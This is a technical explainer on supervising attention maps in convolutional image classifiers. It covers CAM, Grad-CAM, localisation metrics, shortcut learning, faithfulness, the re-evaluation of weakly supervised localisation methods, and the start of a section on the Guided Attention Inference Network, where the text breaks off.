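# Attention Supervision in Convolutional Image Classifiers

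## What a classifier's attention map is and how it can be trained

An image classifier takes in a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow", "duck" or "bicycle". A convolutional neural network is a classifier built from layers of small pattern detectors. People usually train it on images whose labels name what the picture contains and leave out where it is. An attention map is a grid of values over the image that measures how much each region supports the classifier's score for a class. Laid over the photograph as a heatmap, it gives a rough picture of the evidence behind an answer. (Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, have "attention" layers of their own; the word there names a different mechanism.)

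Attention supervision adds two things to the training objective: a person's marking of the relevant image region, and the attention map or a related signal from inside the network. Training then rewards the network for taking its evidence from the marked region. Attention maps were first used to inspect networks, and the two most common kinds can be written in a few lines of algebra.

### From pixels to a class score

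A convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small grid of learned weights, across its input and records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The responses of one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and colours. Later layers take the earlier feature maps as input and respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or an ear. The feature maps get smaller through the network, and near the end there are hundreds of them, each coarse.

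The sign-language classifier in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) has coarse final feature maps of 14×14 cells. Each cell represents a patch of 16×16 pixels, which is too big to separate one finger from the next. A cell's value also depends on pixels outside that patch, because each layer of filters uses neighbouring cells from the layer before.

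Some networks finish with two simple steps. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. The network first averages each feature map down to a single number (global average pooling), and then adds up those numbers with one set of learned weights $w^c_k$ for each class $c$:

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad S^c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k .$$

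The result $S^c$ is the class score. A last function, the softmax, turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one.

### Class activation mapping

Averaging and weighted addition are both linear, so their order makes no difference. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to build the class activation map, or CAM. Put the weights inside the average, and the score becomes the mean of a grid:

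$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the CAM for class $c$. Each cell holds that location's contribution to the score, up to the common factor $1/Z$.

Take a toy network with two feature maps of 2×2 cells, (4, 0; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 0, 4), where the semicolon separates the rows. Let the class weights be 1 and 0.5. Each feature map averages to 1, so the score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The CAM is 1 × (4, 0; 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0; 0, 4) = (4, 0; 0, 2), and the mean of its four cells is 6/4 = 1.5, the class score again. Two thirds of the evidence sits in the top left cell and one third in the bottom right. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, which makes the score the total of the map instead of its mean. The picture is the same.)

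In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) interpret the same algebra differently, treating each cell of the CAM as the output of a small classifier applied to one patch of the image. Ordinary training corrects only the average of these patch scores. The maps (4, 0; 0, 2), (0, 0; 0, 6) and (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) all average to 1.5, so a loss computed only from the class scores is the same for all three. The label therefore doesn't determine where the evidence is located, and attention supervision is an attempt to use that freedom.

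CAMs were still good at finding objects. Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected patch, and tested the boxes on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With some hand-made rules for choosing boxes, their best network had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained on true boxes. Finding objects with a model trained only on image labels is called weakly supervised localisation. However, the maps tended to highlight the parts that distinguish one class from another, such as a dog's head or a barbell's plates, and often missed the rest of the object.

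### Grad-CAM

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling. Many networks do not, and rebuilding one costs some accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the requirement by reading the weights off the gradient. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how fast the score $y^c$ for class $c$ would change if one cell of one feature map changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages it over the cells to get one weight per feature map, forms the weighted sum, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

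$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

In the toy network, the score changes by $w^c_k/4$ for each unit of change in a cell, so the Grad-CAM weights are 0.25 and 0.125. The resulting map is (1, 0; 0, 0.5), which is the CAM divided by four. The main text of *Grad-CAM* equates the CAM and Grad-CAM weights, but the appendix derives them as equal up to a factor of $1/Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor.

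The ReLU in Grad-CAM removes evidence against a class. Suppose a second class has weights −1 and 1. Its score is 0, and its CAM is (−4, 0; 0, 4), so the evidence against the class cancels the evidence for it. Its Grad-CAM map is (0, 0; 0, 1), whose average is no longer proportional to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they left it out, the localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

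Grad-CAM works on VGG-16, a widely used network, without the architectural changes that CAM requires. It located objects about as well using the original network as CAM did using a modified version, with a top-1 localization error of 56.51% against 57.20% and a top-5 error of 46.41% against 45.14%. The original network also classified better, with a top-1 error of 30.38% against 33.40%. Not having to modify the network probably explains much of Grad-CAM's popularity. However, when a network has several layers after the feature maps, Grad-CAM's weights are only a local linear approximation. Averaging the gradient also discards where in the grid it was large, which is one known cause of misleading Grad-CAM maps.

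### Scoring a map against a box

To judge whether a map has improved, researchers compare it with a spatial annotation that marks the relevant region. The annotation can be a box, a mask (an outline filled in pixel by pixel) or a human importance map. Three measures are common for this comparison.

Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that a predicted region $P$ shares with the annotated region $B$, divided by the area that the two cover together:

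$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,B) = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}.$$

IoU needs a region with a definite edge, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a cell counts as part of the region. Suppose the true box is the top left cell of the toy image. A threshold of 3 on the CAM (4, 0; 0, 2) selects only that cell and gives an IoU of 1. A threshold of 1 also selects the bottom right cell, and the IoU drops to 0.5, although the network has not changed.

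Energy in box avoids the threshold. It is the share of the map's positive values that falls inside the annotated region, with $B_{ij}$ equal to 1 inside and 0 outside, and $M^+$ the map with its negative values set to zero:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\, M^{+}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} M^{+}_{ij}} .$$

The energy-based pointing game (EPG) score for the toy image is 4/6, or 0.67. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) prefer EPG to IoU because it keeps the relative importance of the cells. Box size still affects the score, since a flat map scores 0.6 when the box fills 60% of the image.

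MaxBoxAccV2, which Choe and colleagues devised for weakly supervised localisation, is the share of images whose map yields a box that overlaps the true one enough, at the best threshold, averaged over three standards of "enough":

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\ \max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{boxes}(M^{(n)},\tau),\,B^{(n)})\ge\delta\big].$$

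Here $N$ is the number of images, $\tau$ is the threshold on the map, and $\delta$ is the required IoU. The procedure draws a tight box around each connected region above $\tau$ and keeps the box that fits best. Each $\delta$ uses a single $\tau$ for the whole test set, so the threshold can't be tuned for individual images. The map is always for the true class, even when the classifier predicts another, so classification errors aren't counted as localization errors.

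Any localisation score should be compared with one of Choe and colleagues' baselines, which puts the same blurred blob in the middle of every ImageNet picture, with no classifier and no learning. It scored 48.9, while CAM scored 62.4. Photographers centre their subjects, so a method can get a good part of its localisation score just by picking the middle of the picture.

### Three signals that training can shape

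Papers on attention supervision act on different parts of the network under similar names, and the differences affect what a good result can mean.

A map computed after the fact, such as CAM or Grad-CAM, summarises a calculation that has already taken place, so removing the code that draws it does not change any prediction. Supervising such a map therefore works indirectly. Training adjusts the filters and weights until the map looks right, in the hope that the underlying calculation has changed to match.

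A gate is an attention map that the network computes and multiplies into its features before predicting a class. On the toy network, a gate of (1, 0; 0, 0) turns the second feature map into all zeros, so the score falls from 1.5 to 1. The attention-based dropout layer, one of the localisation methods that Choe and colleagues re-tested, does something similar without annotated regions. On some training steps it applies an importance map to the features, and on others it blanks out the highest-scoring region. A supervised gate adds a loss that compares the gate with the annotation. The gate affects the prediction because any features it sets to zero at that layer contribute nothing to later layers. But the features at a cell the gate leaves open may already carry information from far outside that cell.

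The third signal is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. It has the full resolution of the image and doesn't require choosing a layer, but it measures sensitivity only near the current image. Suppose the score is $\min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the amount of some feature. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, yet removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0. A penalty on gradients outside the relevant region could therefore leave the classifier dependent on a feature there.

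The methods also disagree with one another on an ordinary network. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods (procedures that divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input) on four tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that they found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. So when training improves one kind of map, the others still need to be checked.

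### The common objective

Almost every method fits one template, which Rao and colleagues set out for their comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} .$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The guidance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$ is small when the map, gate or gradient lies in the chosen region. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the guidance loss relative to the classification loss, so $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

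In a training step with a Grad-CAM map, the network first processes the image and produces scores. A backward pass then gives the gradients used in the map for the labelled class. The program compares the map with the box, adds the two losses, and runs a second backward pass to find how each weight should change. The second pass differentiates through the map, so the map must be a differentiable function of the weights, which rules out some attribution methods. This pass also adds training time. Photographs with several labelled objects would need a map for each, so Rao and colleagues save time by picking one class at random per image.

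The guidance loss and the classification loss can conflict in the toy network. Suppose the guidance loss is the negative of the energy in box, and the box covers the top left cell. The energy starts at 0.67. Training can raise it to 0.91 by cutting the second class weight from 0.5 to 0.1, which changes the CAM to (4, 0; 0, 0.4) and lowers the class score from 1.5 to 1.1. If the second feature was helping to distinguish the classes, this cut raises the classification loss, so minimizing that loss works against the change. The classification loss rises very little if the first feature is enough to distinguish them.

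### Shortcuts, and what guidance is meant to gain

People mainly want a different map because they suspect that the network gets the right answers by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut by how a rule based on it performs. The rule does well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically. Ordinary tests use images from the same source, so their scores cannot expose a shortcut. The paper's examples include networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. Another is a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with how common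 the disease was at each hospital.

Choe and colleagues show how the same problem prevents accurate localisation. Photographs of ducks contain far more water than feet. If a patch of water is stronger evidence for the label "duck" than a patch showing feet, even a perfect estimate of the evidence in every patch ranks water above feet, and no threshold on these estimates can separate the bird from the background. A better network trained on the same labels would not help, because the missing information has to come from another source, such as a box around the duck.

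More varied training data would also fix the problem. Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of water without ducks. Selvaraju and colleagues did something similar with a classifier of doctors and nurses, trained on 250 search-engine images per class. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles; 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the classes the same size, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90% without a guidance loss. Guidance looks most attractive where such counterexamples are hard to collect and bounding boxes are easy to get.

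The doctor-and-nurse case also shows a limit of spatial supervision, which can move a network from the background to the object but doesn't control which property of the object the network uses. A face lies inside any box drawn around a person, so a guidance loss built on that box would not have penalized the network for relying on the face. Such a loss also wouldn't correct a reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label a picture of a cat as an elephant because the cat has the texture of elephant skin.

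The most modest hope for attention supervision is better localisation, since the training rewards it directly. The most ambitious is that the model will rely less on shortcuts and so be more accurate where they mislead. A third hope, between these two, is for a more readable model, whose maps help a person judge its answers. There is some evidence that maps can do this. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from a detailed variant of Grad-CAM for two networks that had given the same correct answer. The workers rated the more accurate network more reliable, by an average of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. A method may achieve some of these gains without the others. *CAMAL* (2026) reports that supervising attention with segmentation masks mainly improved the quality of the attention, while gains in task performance were "more modest and context-dependent".

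### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attention map can be good in two separate senses. Plausibility is how well the map matches what people think is relevant, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier's output actually depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models, and it applies fairly easily to images.

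A map can be plausible or faithful without being both. The blob in the middle of the frame is fairly plausible but unfaithful, since it has no connection to any classifier. A map that highlights the water behind a duck looks wrong, but it may accurately describe a network that has learned to recognise water. That second map is the useful one for finding shortcuts. Energy in box, IoU and MaxBoxAccV2 would all give it a low score, because they measure plausibility by comparing the map with an annotation.

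Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they argue, nobody can supply training labels for faithfulness. Attention supervision has this problem because a box drawn by a person records what the network should use. Training a map to match the box therefore trains plausibility, and can improve faithfulness only as a side effect, by changing what the network does.

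Training the toy network need not produce that change. Suppose the second feature detects water. Training could adjust the filters so that this feature fires in the top left cell, inside the box, instead of the bottom right. Its map becomes (4, 0; 0, 0), the CAM becomes (6, 0; 0, 0), the energy in box reaches 1, and the score is still 1.5. If the top left cell draws on a wide enough area to detect the water, the network depends on water exactly as before. CAM still describes the last layer's arithmetic correctly, but the inference from a cell to the patch of pixels beneath it can fail. The common objective does not rule this out, and it could be detected only by altering the image or the network and observing the output. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained networks behave this way.

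Being part of the calculation does not prove that a gate's map shows how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other, and they cite attention mechanisms in language models as a case where later work cast doubt on it. Evidence that people work better with the explanations is not proof either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

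They also think that no explanation short of the whole model can be strictly faithful, because it always leaves something out, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. This seems right for heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the effect of masking patches of the image and found a rank correlation of 0.254, which is higher than CAM's 0.208 but far below 1.

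A map's neatness is a poor guide to how accurately it shows the evidence a network uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* compares Grad-CAM with its refinement, Grad-CAM++, on the sign-language classifier. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The researchers kept the Grad-CAM maps because they judged that the network gathers evidence from the whole hand, which the broader maps show more accurately. A guidance loss based on finger outlines would have rewarded the tighter maps.

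## Weakly supervised localisation: hiding and erasing parts of the image

Drawing a box around every object in a large photo collection takes far more work than naming the objects. If a classifier's map showed where the objects are, researchers could train on names alone and could use the loosely labelled pictures on the Web. CAM partly achieved this, but its boxes were often too small. On a bird, for example, the map might cover only the head.

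A box around only the bird's head is nearly useless for locating the whole bird. If the head fills a fifth of the true box, a predicted box that fits the head perfectly has an IoU of 0.2, and the usual test counts anything below 0.5 as a miss.

### Why the map stops at the head

Training on labels changes a network very little once it is nearly certain of the correct answer. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and $S$ is that class's score, the classification loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to $S$ is $p-1$. The size of this derivative falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.02 at $p = 0.98$. So if a network can already identify a species from the head, further training does little to make it use the legs and tail as well. Parts that many species share would be weak evidence anyway.

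Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, describe the same pattern in pictures of dogs, where the map highlights the face. CAM's average pooling encourages a network to respond to more of the object than max pooling does, because every cell adds to the score. Max pooling keeps only the highest cell of each feature map. But even with average pooling, the network can rely on the face alone if that is enough to classify the image.

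### Hiding patches at random

Singh and Lee's remedy changes only the training images. They divide a 224×224-pixel image into 16 squares and hide each square with probability 0.5, choosing again each time the image is used. Sometimes this hides a dog's face, so the network has to recognise the dog from its legs and tail. At test time it receives the whole image. An earlier method hid patches only at test time, to find out which ones mattered, but Singh and Lee argue that by then the network has already learned to rely on the face.

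The size of the squares affects how often a whole face is hidden. A face that fits inside one square disappears in half of the training views, while one spread over four squares disappears completely in one view out of sixteen, or about three times in the 55 passes through the data that Singh and Lee used for AlexNet. They tried squares from 16 to 56 pixels wide and a version that mixed the sizes.

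Singh and Lee filled the hidden pixels with the average colour of the training set. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the pixels $x$ beneath it. Replacing those pixels with the average colour $\mu$ gives $w^\top \mu$, which is also the filter's average response to ordinary pixels. The average response therefore stays the same between training and testing, although the test images don't contain flat squares with sharp edges.

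With the true class given, the share of ImageNet images whose predicted box reached an IoU of 0.5 rose from 54.90% to 58.68% on AlexNet, and from 58.41% to 60.29% on GoogLeNet, a deeper network. Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 60.23% to 58.68% on AlexNet and from 71.95% to 70.70% on GoogLeNet. Singh and Lee suggest that a network that has never seen a complete image may not learn how some parts go together.

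Two of their side experiments support the explanation. Dropping individual pixels at the same 50% rate, in both training and testing, gave only 53.48% on AlexNet, presumably because a face is still recognisable with half its pixels missing. With max pooling, where one strong spot is enough, hiding squares raised the score from 50.40% to 59.27%, slightly above its score with average pooling. So hiding parts can widen the map even when the pooling step doesn't reward the network for responding to more of the object.

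### Erasing what the network already uses

Random hiding spends many training views on covering up sky. Adversarial erasing aims at the important region directly. In the version by Wei and colleagues (2017), to which Singh and Lee compare their own method, one trains a classifier, erases the region it relied on, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. The regions from successive rounds add up to an outline of the object. This takes several training runs, and Wei and colleagues also used a separate detector of conspicuous regions to tidy the result. There is an obvious hazard in the procedure. Once the whole duck is gone, the water still predicts "duck", and the next round will collect the water. (The attention mining loss of the Guided Attention Inference Network later built the erasing idea into the training objective of a single network.)

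Adversarial complementary learning, or ACoL (2018), does the erasing inside one network with two classification branches. The first branch produces a CAM. Wherever that CAM exceeds a threshold, the network sets the internal features to zero, and the second branch classifies from what remains. In the toy network of the previous section, the CAM (4, 0; 0, 2) becomes (1, 0; 0, 0.5) after division by its maximum. A threshold of 0.6 erases the top left cell, so the second branch has to use the evidence at the bottom right. The two branches together then cover more of the bird if that cell holds its tail, but they cover background too if the cell holds water. A threshold of 0.4 erases both cells and leaves the second branch no evidence to classify from.

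Self-produced Guidance, or SPG (2018), turns the network's own attention map into a training mask. It labels pixels above an upper threshold as foreground and those below a lower threshold as background, and ignores the rest during training. Extra branches of the network then learn from this mask as ground truth. Like attention supervision, SPG uses a loss that compares a prediction with a mask, but its mask contains no information from outside the network. If the map scores water highly for the class "duck", SPG will therefore label the water as duck and train on that label.

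The attention-based dropout layer, or ADL (2019), does not use ACoL's second branch. It sometimes strengthens the high-scoring region and sometimes blanks it out. One setting controls how often it blanks the region, and another controls how large a region it removes. CutMix (2019) goes back to editing the input image. It pastes a patch from one training picture into another and mixes the two labels to match.

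From CAM to ADL, the reported share of images for which a network got both the class and the bounding box right rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Choe, Oh and colleagues called this improvement illusory in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), the conference paper that preceded the journal article used in the previous section. Two of the paper's six authors had invented ADL and three had worked on CutMix, so they were criticising their own methods as well as other people's.

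Their first complaint was that the methods had relied on bounding boxes indirectly, to choose hyperparameters. These are settings that training doesn't learn, such as how much to hide, how often, and above which threshold, and each new method added more of them. Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL compared such settings on the test images, using the test boxes. SPG ran a grid search over thresholds. A method tuned this way has had help from the annotation it is supposed to do without, and a method with more settings has more chances to benefit.

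The other complaint was about the threshold that turns a map into a box, which many papers fixed at 20% of the map's maximum. Suppose a strip of four cells contains a bird's head, breast and tail, then water. One method gives the map (1, 0.15, 0.12, 0) and another gives (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0). At a threshold of 0.2, the first map selects only the head, for an IoU of 1/3, and the second selects the whole bird, for an IoU of 1. At 0.1, both select the whole bird. The two maps rank the cells identically, so the apparent gain comes from the choice of threshold. Choe and colleagues found something similar in real maps. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the scores from a duck's face over its body, but the best box obtainable from each map was about as good as CAM's.

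Their protocol splits each dataset into three parts. They train on the largest, which has only class labels. They choose hyperparameters on a small part with boxes or masks, which has 10 images per class for ImageNet, 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. From OpenImages they took 100 classes with pixel masks. The third part is for the final test. They tried 30 random hyperparameter settings for each method on every combination of the three datasets and three networks (VGG, Inception and ResNet-50), which took about 9,000 GPU hours. The test uses each method's best threshold, so that a fixed threshold doesn't favour some methods over others.

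| Method | What it does in training | Average score, conference version | Average score, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Labels only | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Hides random squares | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| ACoL | Erases the first branch's evidence for the second | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| SPG | Uses confident pixels as labels | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| ADL | Blanks or strengthens the high-scoring region | 59.9 | 62.7 |
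| CutMix | Pastes in patches from other images | 60.9 | 64.0 |

Each average covers all nine combinations and mixes two measures. The conference column uses MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet and CUB, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the map with a mask for OpenImages. Choe and colleagues switched CUB to masks as well for the journal version, so the two columns aren't comparable. CAM ranks first in both columns.

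The order of the other methods is less certain. In the main results of the conference paper, which used an older measure requiring an IoU of only 0.5, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.2 points above CAM and CutMix 0.1 points above it. Results for single combinations of dataset and network varied much more. On CUB, Hide-and-Seek gained 4.9 points with ResNet-50 and lost 4.4 with Inception. This variation helps explain why so many papers reported gains. In the journal version, Choe and colleagues note that every paper since CAM had used a nearly new pairing of dataset and network, and a paper that tests only one pairing can easily happen to use a favourable one.

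Erasing seemed to harm localisation. Choe and colleagues plotted the scores against the settings and found that localisation improved as the methods erased smaller regions and erased less often. ACoL and SPG were also hard to train. On CUB, 43% of ACoL runs and 37% of SPG runs failed to converge.

Hiding and erasing may also improve classification. In the journal version, the Hide-and-Seek and ACoL networks classified better than the plain ones, by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average, and Choe and colleagues recommend both methods for regularising a classifier, meaning to stop it from fitting accidents of the training set. The recommendation is less convincing because both average gains come entirely from one combination, VGG on CUB, where the plain network got 50.1% right, against 75.9% with Hide-and-Seek and 71.8% with ACoL. The researchers had picked the hyperparameters for localisation, so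 the plain network's 50.1% may reflect an unlucky choice of settings.

### What a few boxes can do

If the protocol allows some annotated images for tuning, one could also train on them. Choe and colleagues tried this as a "few-shot" baseline, meaning one that learns from a few examples per class. They trained a convolutional network with one output per location to predict whether each pixel belongs to the foreground. The training targets were masks on OpenImages, while on ImageNet and CUB they counted every pixel inside a box as foreground.

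This baseline averaged 71.9, against 61.2 for CAM. The margin was 1.6 points on ImageNet, 11.5 on OpenImages and 19.1 on CUB. The first version of the paper left no images for choosing the baseline's hyperparameters. In the journal version, Choe and colleagues set aside a fifth of the annotated images for this before training the final model on all of them, and the baseline still beat CAM, by 72.3 to 64.5. It overtook CAM with one annotated image per class on CUB and OpenImages, and with three per class on ImageNet.

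The main reason is that a box shows how far an object extends, which a class label doesn't. The differences between datasets fit this explanation. The baseline only has to learn what foreground looks like, and on CUB the foreground is always a bird, so one image per class gives it 200 examples of birds. OpenImages has masks, which give even more detail than boxes. The margin was smallest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 very different classes, so an annotated example of one class helps less with the others.

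The result is encouraging for attention supervision, since it means that even a few spatial annotations can teach a network something that a million image-level labels do not determine. It also makes weakly supervised localisation seem an odd choice, because someone with the boxes to tune such a method properly would probably do better to train on them.

### Later methods

This conclusion covers methods published up to 2019 and GC-Net, which the journal version added and which scored 9.9 points below CAM on ImageNet. Some later methods have done better under the same protocol.

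Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *MinMaxCAM*, start from the observation that maps can also be too large. On some networks CAM lights up the background or even the whole picture. Their method alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary classification training. In the second, they multiply each image $I_i$ by its own map $H_i$, compute the features $f_i$ of the product with the convolutional layers frozen, and adjust only the final class weights to reduce a weighted sum of two terms:

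$$\mathrm{CRR} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i,j}\lVert f_i - f_j\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FRR} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i \lVert f_i - f_i^{o}\rVert^2 .$$

Here $S$ is the number of images of one class in the group (five in most of their experiments), and $f_i^{o}$ is the features of the unmasked image. The first term encourages masked images of the same class to have similar features, which favours removing the backgrounds, where the images differ. On its own, this term could be satisfied by a map of zeros, since the masked images would all be black. The second term encourages the masked image to have features similar to those of the full image, and a map that keeps everything would satisfy it. The balance between the two terms determines how much of the image the map keeps.

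Wang and colleagues report that MinMaxCAM improves on CAM's MaxBoxAccV2 by 2.2 points with VGG-16 and 2.0 with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and by 6.5 and 4.3 points on CUB. They took most of the competing scores from the 2020 re-evaluation, so the comparison is reasonably like for like, although they ran their own method themselves. MinMaxCAM beats the conference version's few-shot figures on ImageNet with VGG-16 but falls below them in the other five combinations that both papers tested. So it's no longer true that nothing beats CAM, but having a few boxes still gives better results in most of these comparisons.

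Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, think the 2020 protocol is still too generous because it chooses the model with true boxes and the threshold with test boxes, which someone with only labels would not have. When the researchers used true boxes for both choices, CAM on ResNet-50 put an acceptable box (an IoU of at least 0.5) on 70.4% of the CUB images. When they chose the model by its classification accuracy and set the threshold automatically from the map alone, the figure fell to 29.4% on CUB, and from 64.1% to 46.8% on ImageNet.

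They replace true boxes with machine-made ones. An existing program proposes boxes on the validation images, and a classifier's map helps to pick the right one. These pseudo-boxes are then used to choose both the model and the threshold. With boxes derived from CLIP, a network trained on millions of captioned pictures from the Internet, CAM recovered to 68.0% on CUB and 63.9% on ImageNet. With Selective Search, a hand-designed program that learns nothing from data, CAM reached only 22.8% and 45.9%. The protocol therefore removes the need for true boxes on one's own dataset, but it depends on a good model that others have trained on a lot of other data. The CLIP boxes overlapped the true ones with an average IoU of 0.69 on the CUB validation images, while CAM's own boxes averaged 0.57 on the test images. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but one might reasonably skip CAM and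 use CLIP's boxes.

Murtaza and colleagues also ran a much larger search, testing eight methods from 2016 to 2023 with 180 shared settings each. On ImageNet, the erasing methods again scored within about a point of CAM. On CUB they beat CAM, with 75.5% for Hide-and-Seek, 74.6% for ACoL and 75.8% for ADL, all on ResNet-50 and tuned with true boxes. This weakens the 2020 conclusion for birds, at least on ResNet-50. Transformer-based methods scored highest. SAT, from 2023, reached 91.3% on CUB and 70.1% on ImageNet, close to the 94.0% and 68.7% that Murtaza and colleagues quote for the few-shot baseline. The transformer methods changed the network as well as the training, so their scores don't show that a convolutional classifier's map can be as accurate.

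### Whole objects and true descriptions

All of these scores treat a map of the head as a failure. But if a classifier identifies birds by their heads, so that repainting the body would not change its output, then that map is accurate even though it fails the box test. A map of the whole bird would pass the test despite wrongly marking most of the area it covers as important to the classifier. Covering the object is therefore a goal for localisers that a classifier's map need not meet.

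Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, reject box scores as a test of explanations, because comparing a map with a true box leaves out the classifier. They call it confirmation bias to reward a map for agreeing with what people expect. (Seong Joon Oh, a lead author of the 2020 re-evaluation, is one of the textbook's authors too.)

In the journal version of the re-evaluation, Choe and colleagues took the networks they had used for CAM on OpenImages and drew other kinds of map from them. They present this as a test of localisation, but it also illustrates that a map with a higher localisation score doesn't necessarily explain the network better. CAM scored 60.5 on average and plain pixel gradients scored 54.8. SmoothGrad, which averages the pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 44.4, less than the 46.7 of the blurred blob in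 the middle of the picture, but that doesn't make the blob a better explanation of those networks.

The few-shot baseline's maps beat CAM's by a wide margin. But they do not explain any classification, because the network that produces them only separates foreground from background and does not classify species.

The two goals can also conflict during training. Murtaza and colleagues tracked CAM as a network trained on CUB. The boxes were best after a few passes through the data and then got worse, while classification accuracy kept rising until near the end. Stopping early to get good boxes therefore means accepting a less accurate classifier. One plausible explanation is that the network first responds to birds in general and then narrows down to the parts that distinguish species. If so, the shrinking map reflects a real change in what the network uses.

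A wide map can still be accurate. Hide-and-Seek changes the classifier's behaviour but not how the map is computed. A network that has had to recognise dogs without seeing their faces may really use the legs and tail, in which case a map of the whole dog describes it correctly. But lowering the threshold on an ordinary CAM also produces a wider box, without changing the network. Measuring how far accuracy falls when the heads are hidden in the test images would help to distinguish these cases. Overlap with a ground-truth box cannot distinguish them, since it can be the same in both.

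## The Guided Attention Inference Network

The few-shot baseline in the previous section located objects well after training on a few boxes or masks, but it could no longer classify images. The Guided Attention Inference Network (GAIN) can use the same kind of information to train a working classifier. *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) made the Grad-CAM map part of the training objective, so that training could change the map and the classifier together. The basic method builds on the erasing idea and needs only class labels. An extended version also uses masks for a small share of the training images.

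Li and colleagues wanted to correct two faults in ordinary attention maps. Some maps cover only a small part of the object, such as a bird's head, and others highlight the background because it always appears with the object. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, had already traced the poor localisation of boats and trains to the second fault, since trains, for example, nearly always stand on tracks. *Track and Transfer* (2016), which used video to help train object detectors, reports the same problem with boats. Water was the region that best distinguished boat pictures, because it seldom appeared in pictures of the other classes.

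### Two passes through one network

GAIN processes every training image twice with the same weights, in two passes that Li and colleagues call streams. The classification stream takes the intact image, computes the usual classification loss and produces a Grad-CAM map $A^c$ for each class $c$ in the label. The backward pass that yields the Grad-CAM weights does not update the network. GAIN then uses the map to determine which pixels to remove from the image, and the attention mining stream classifies what is left.

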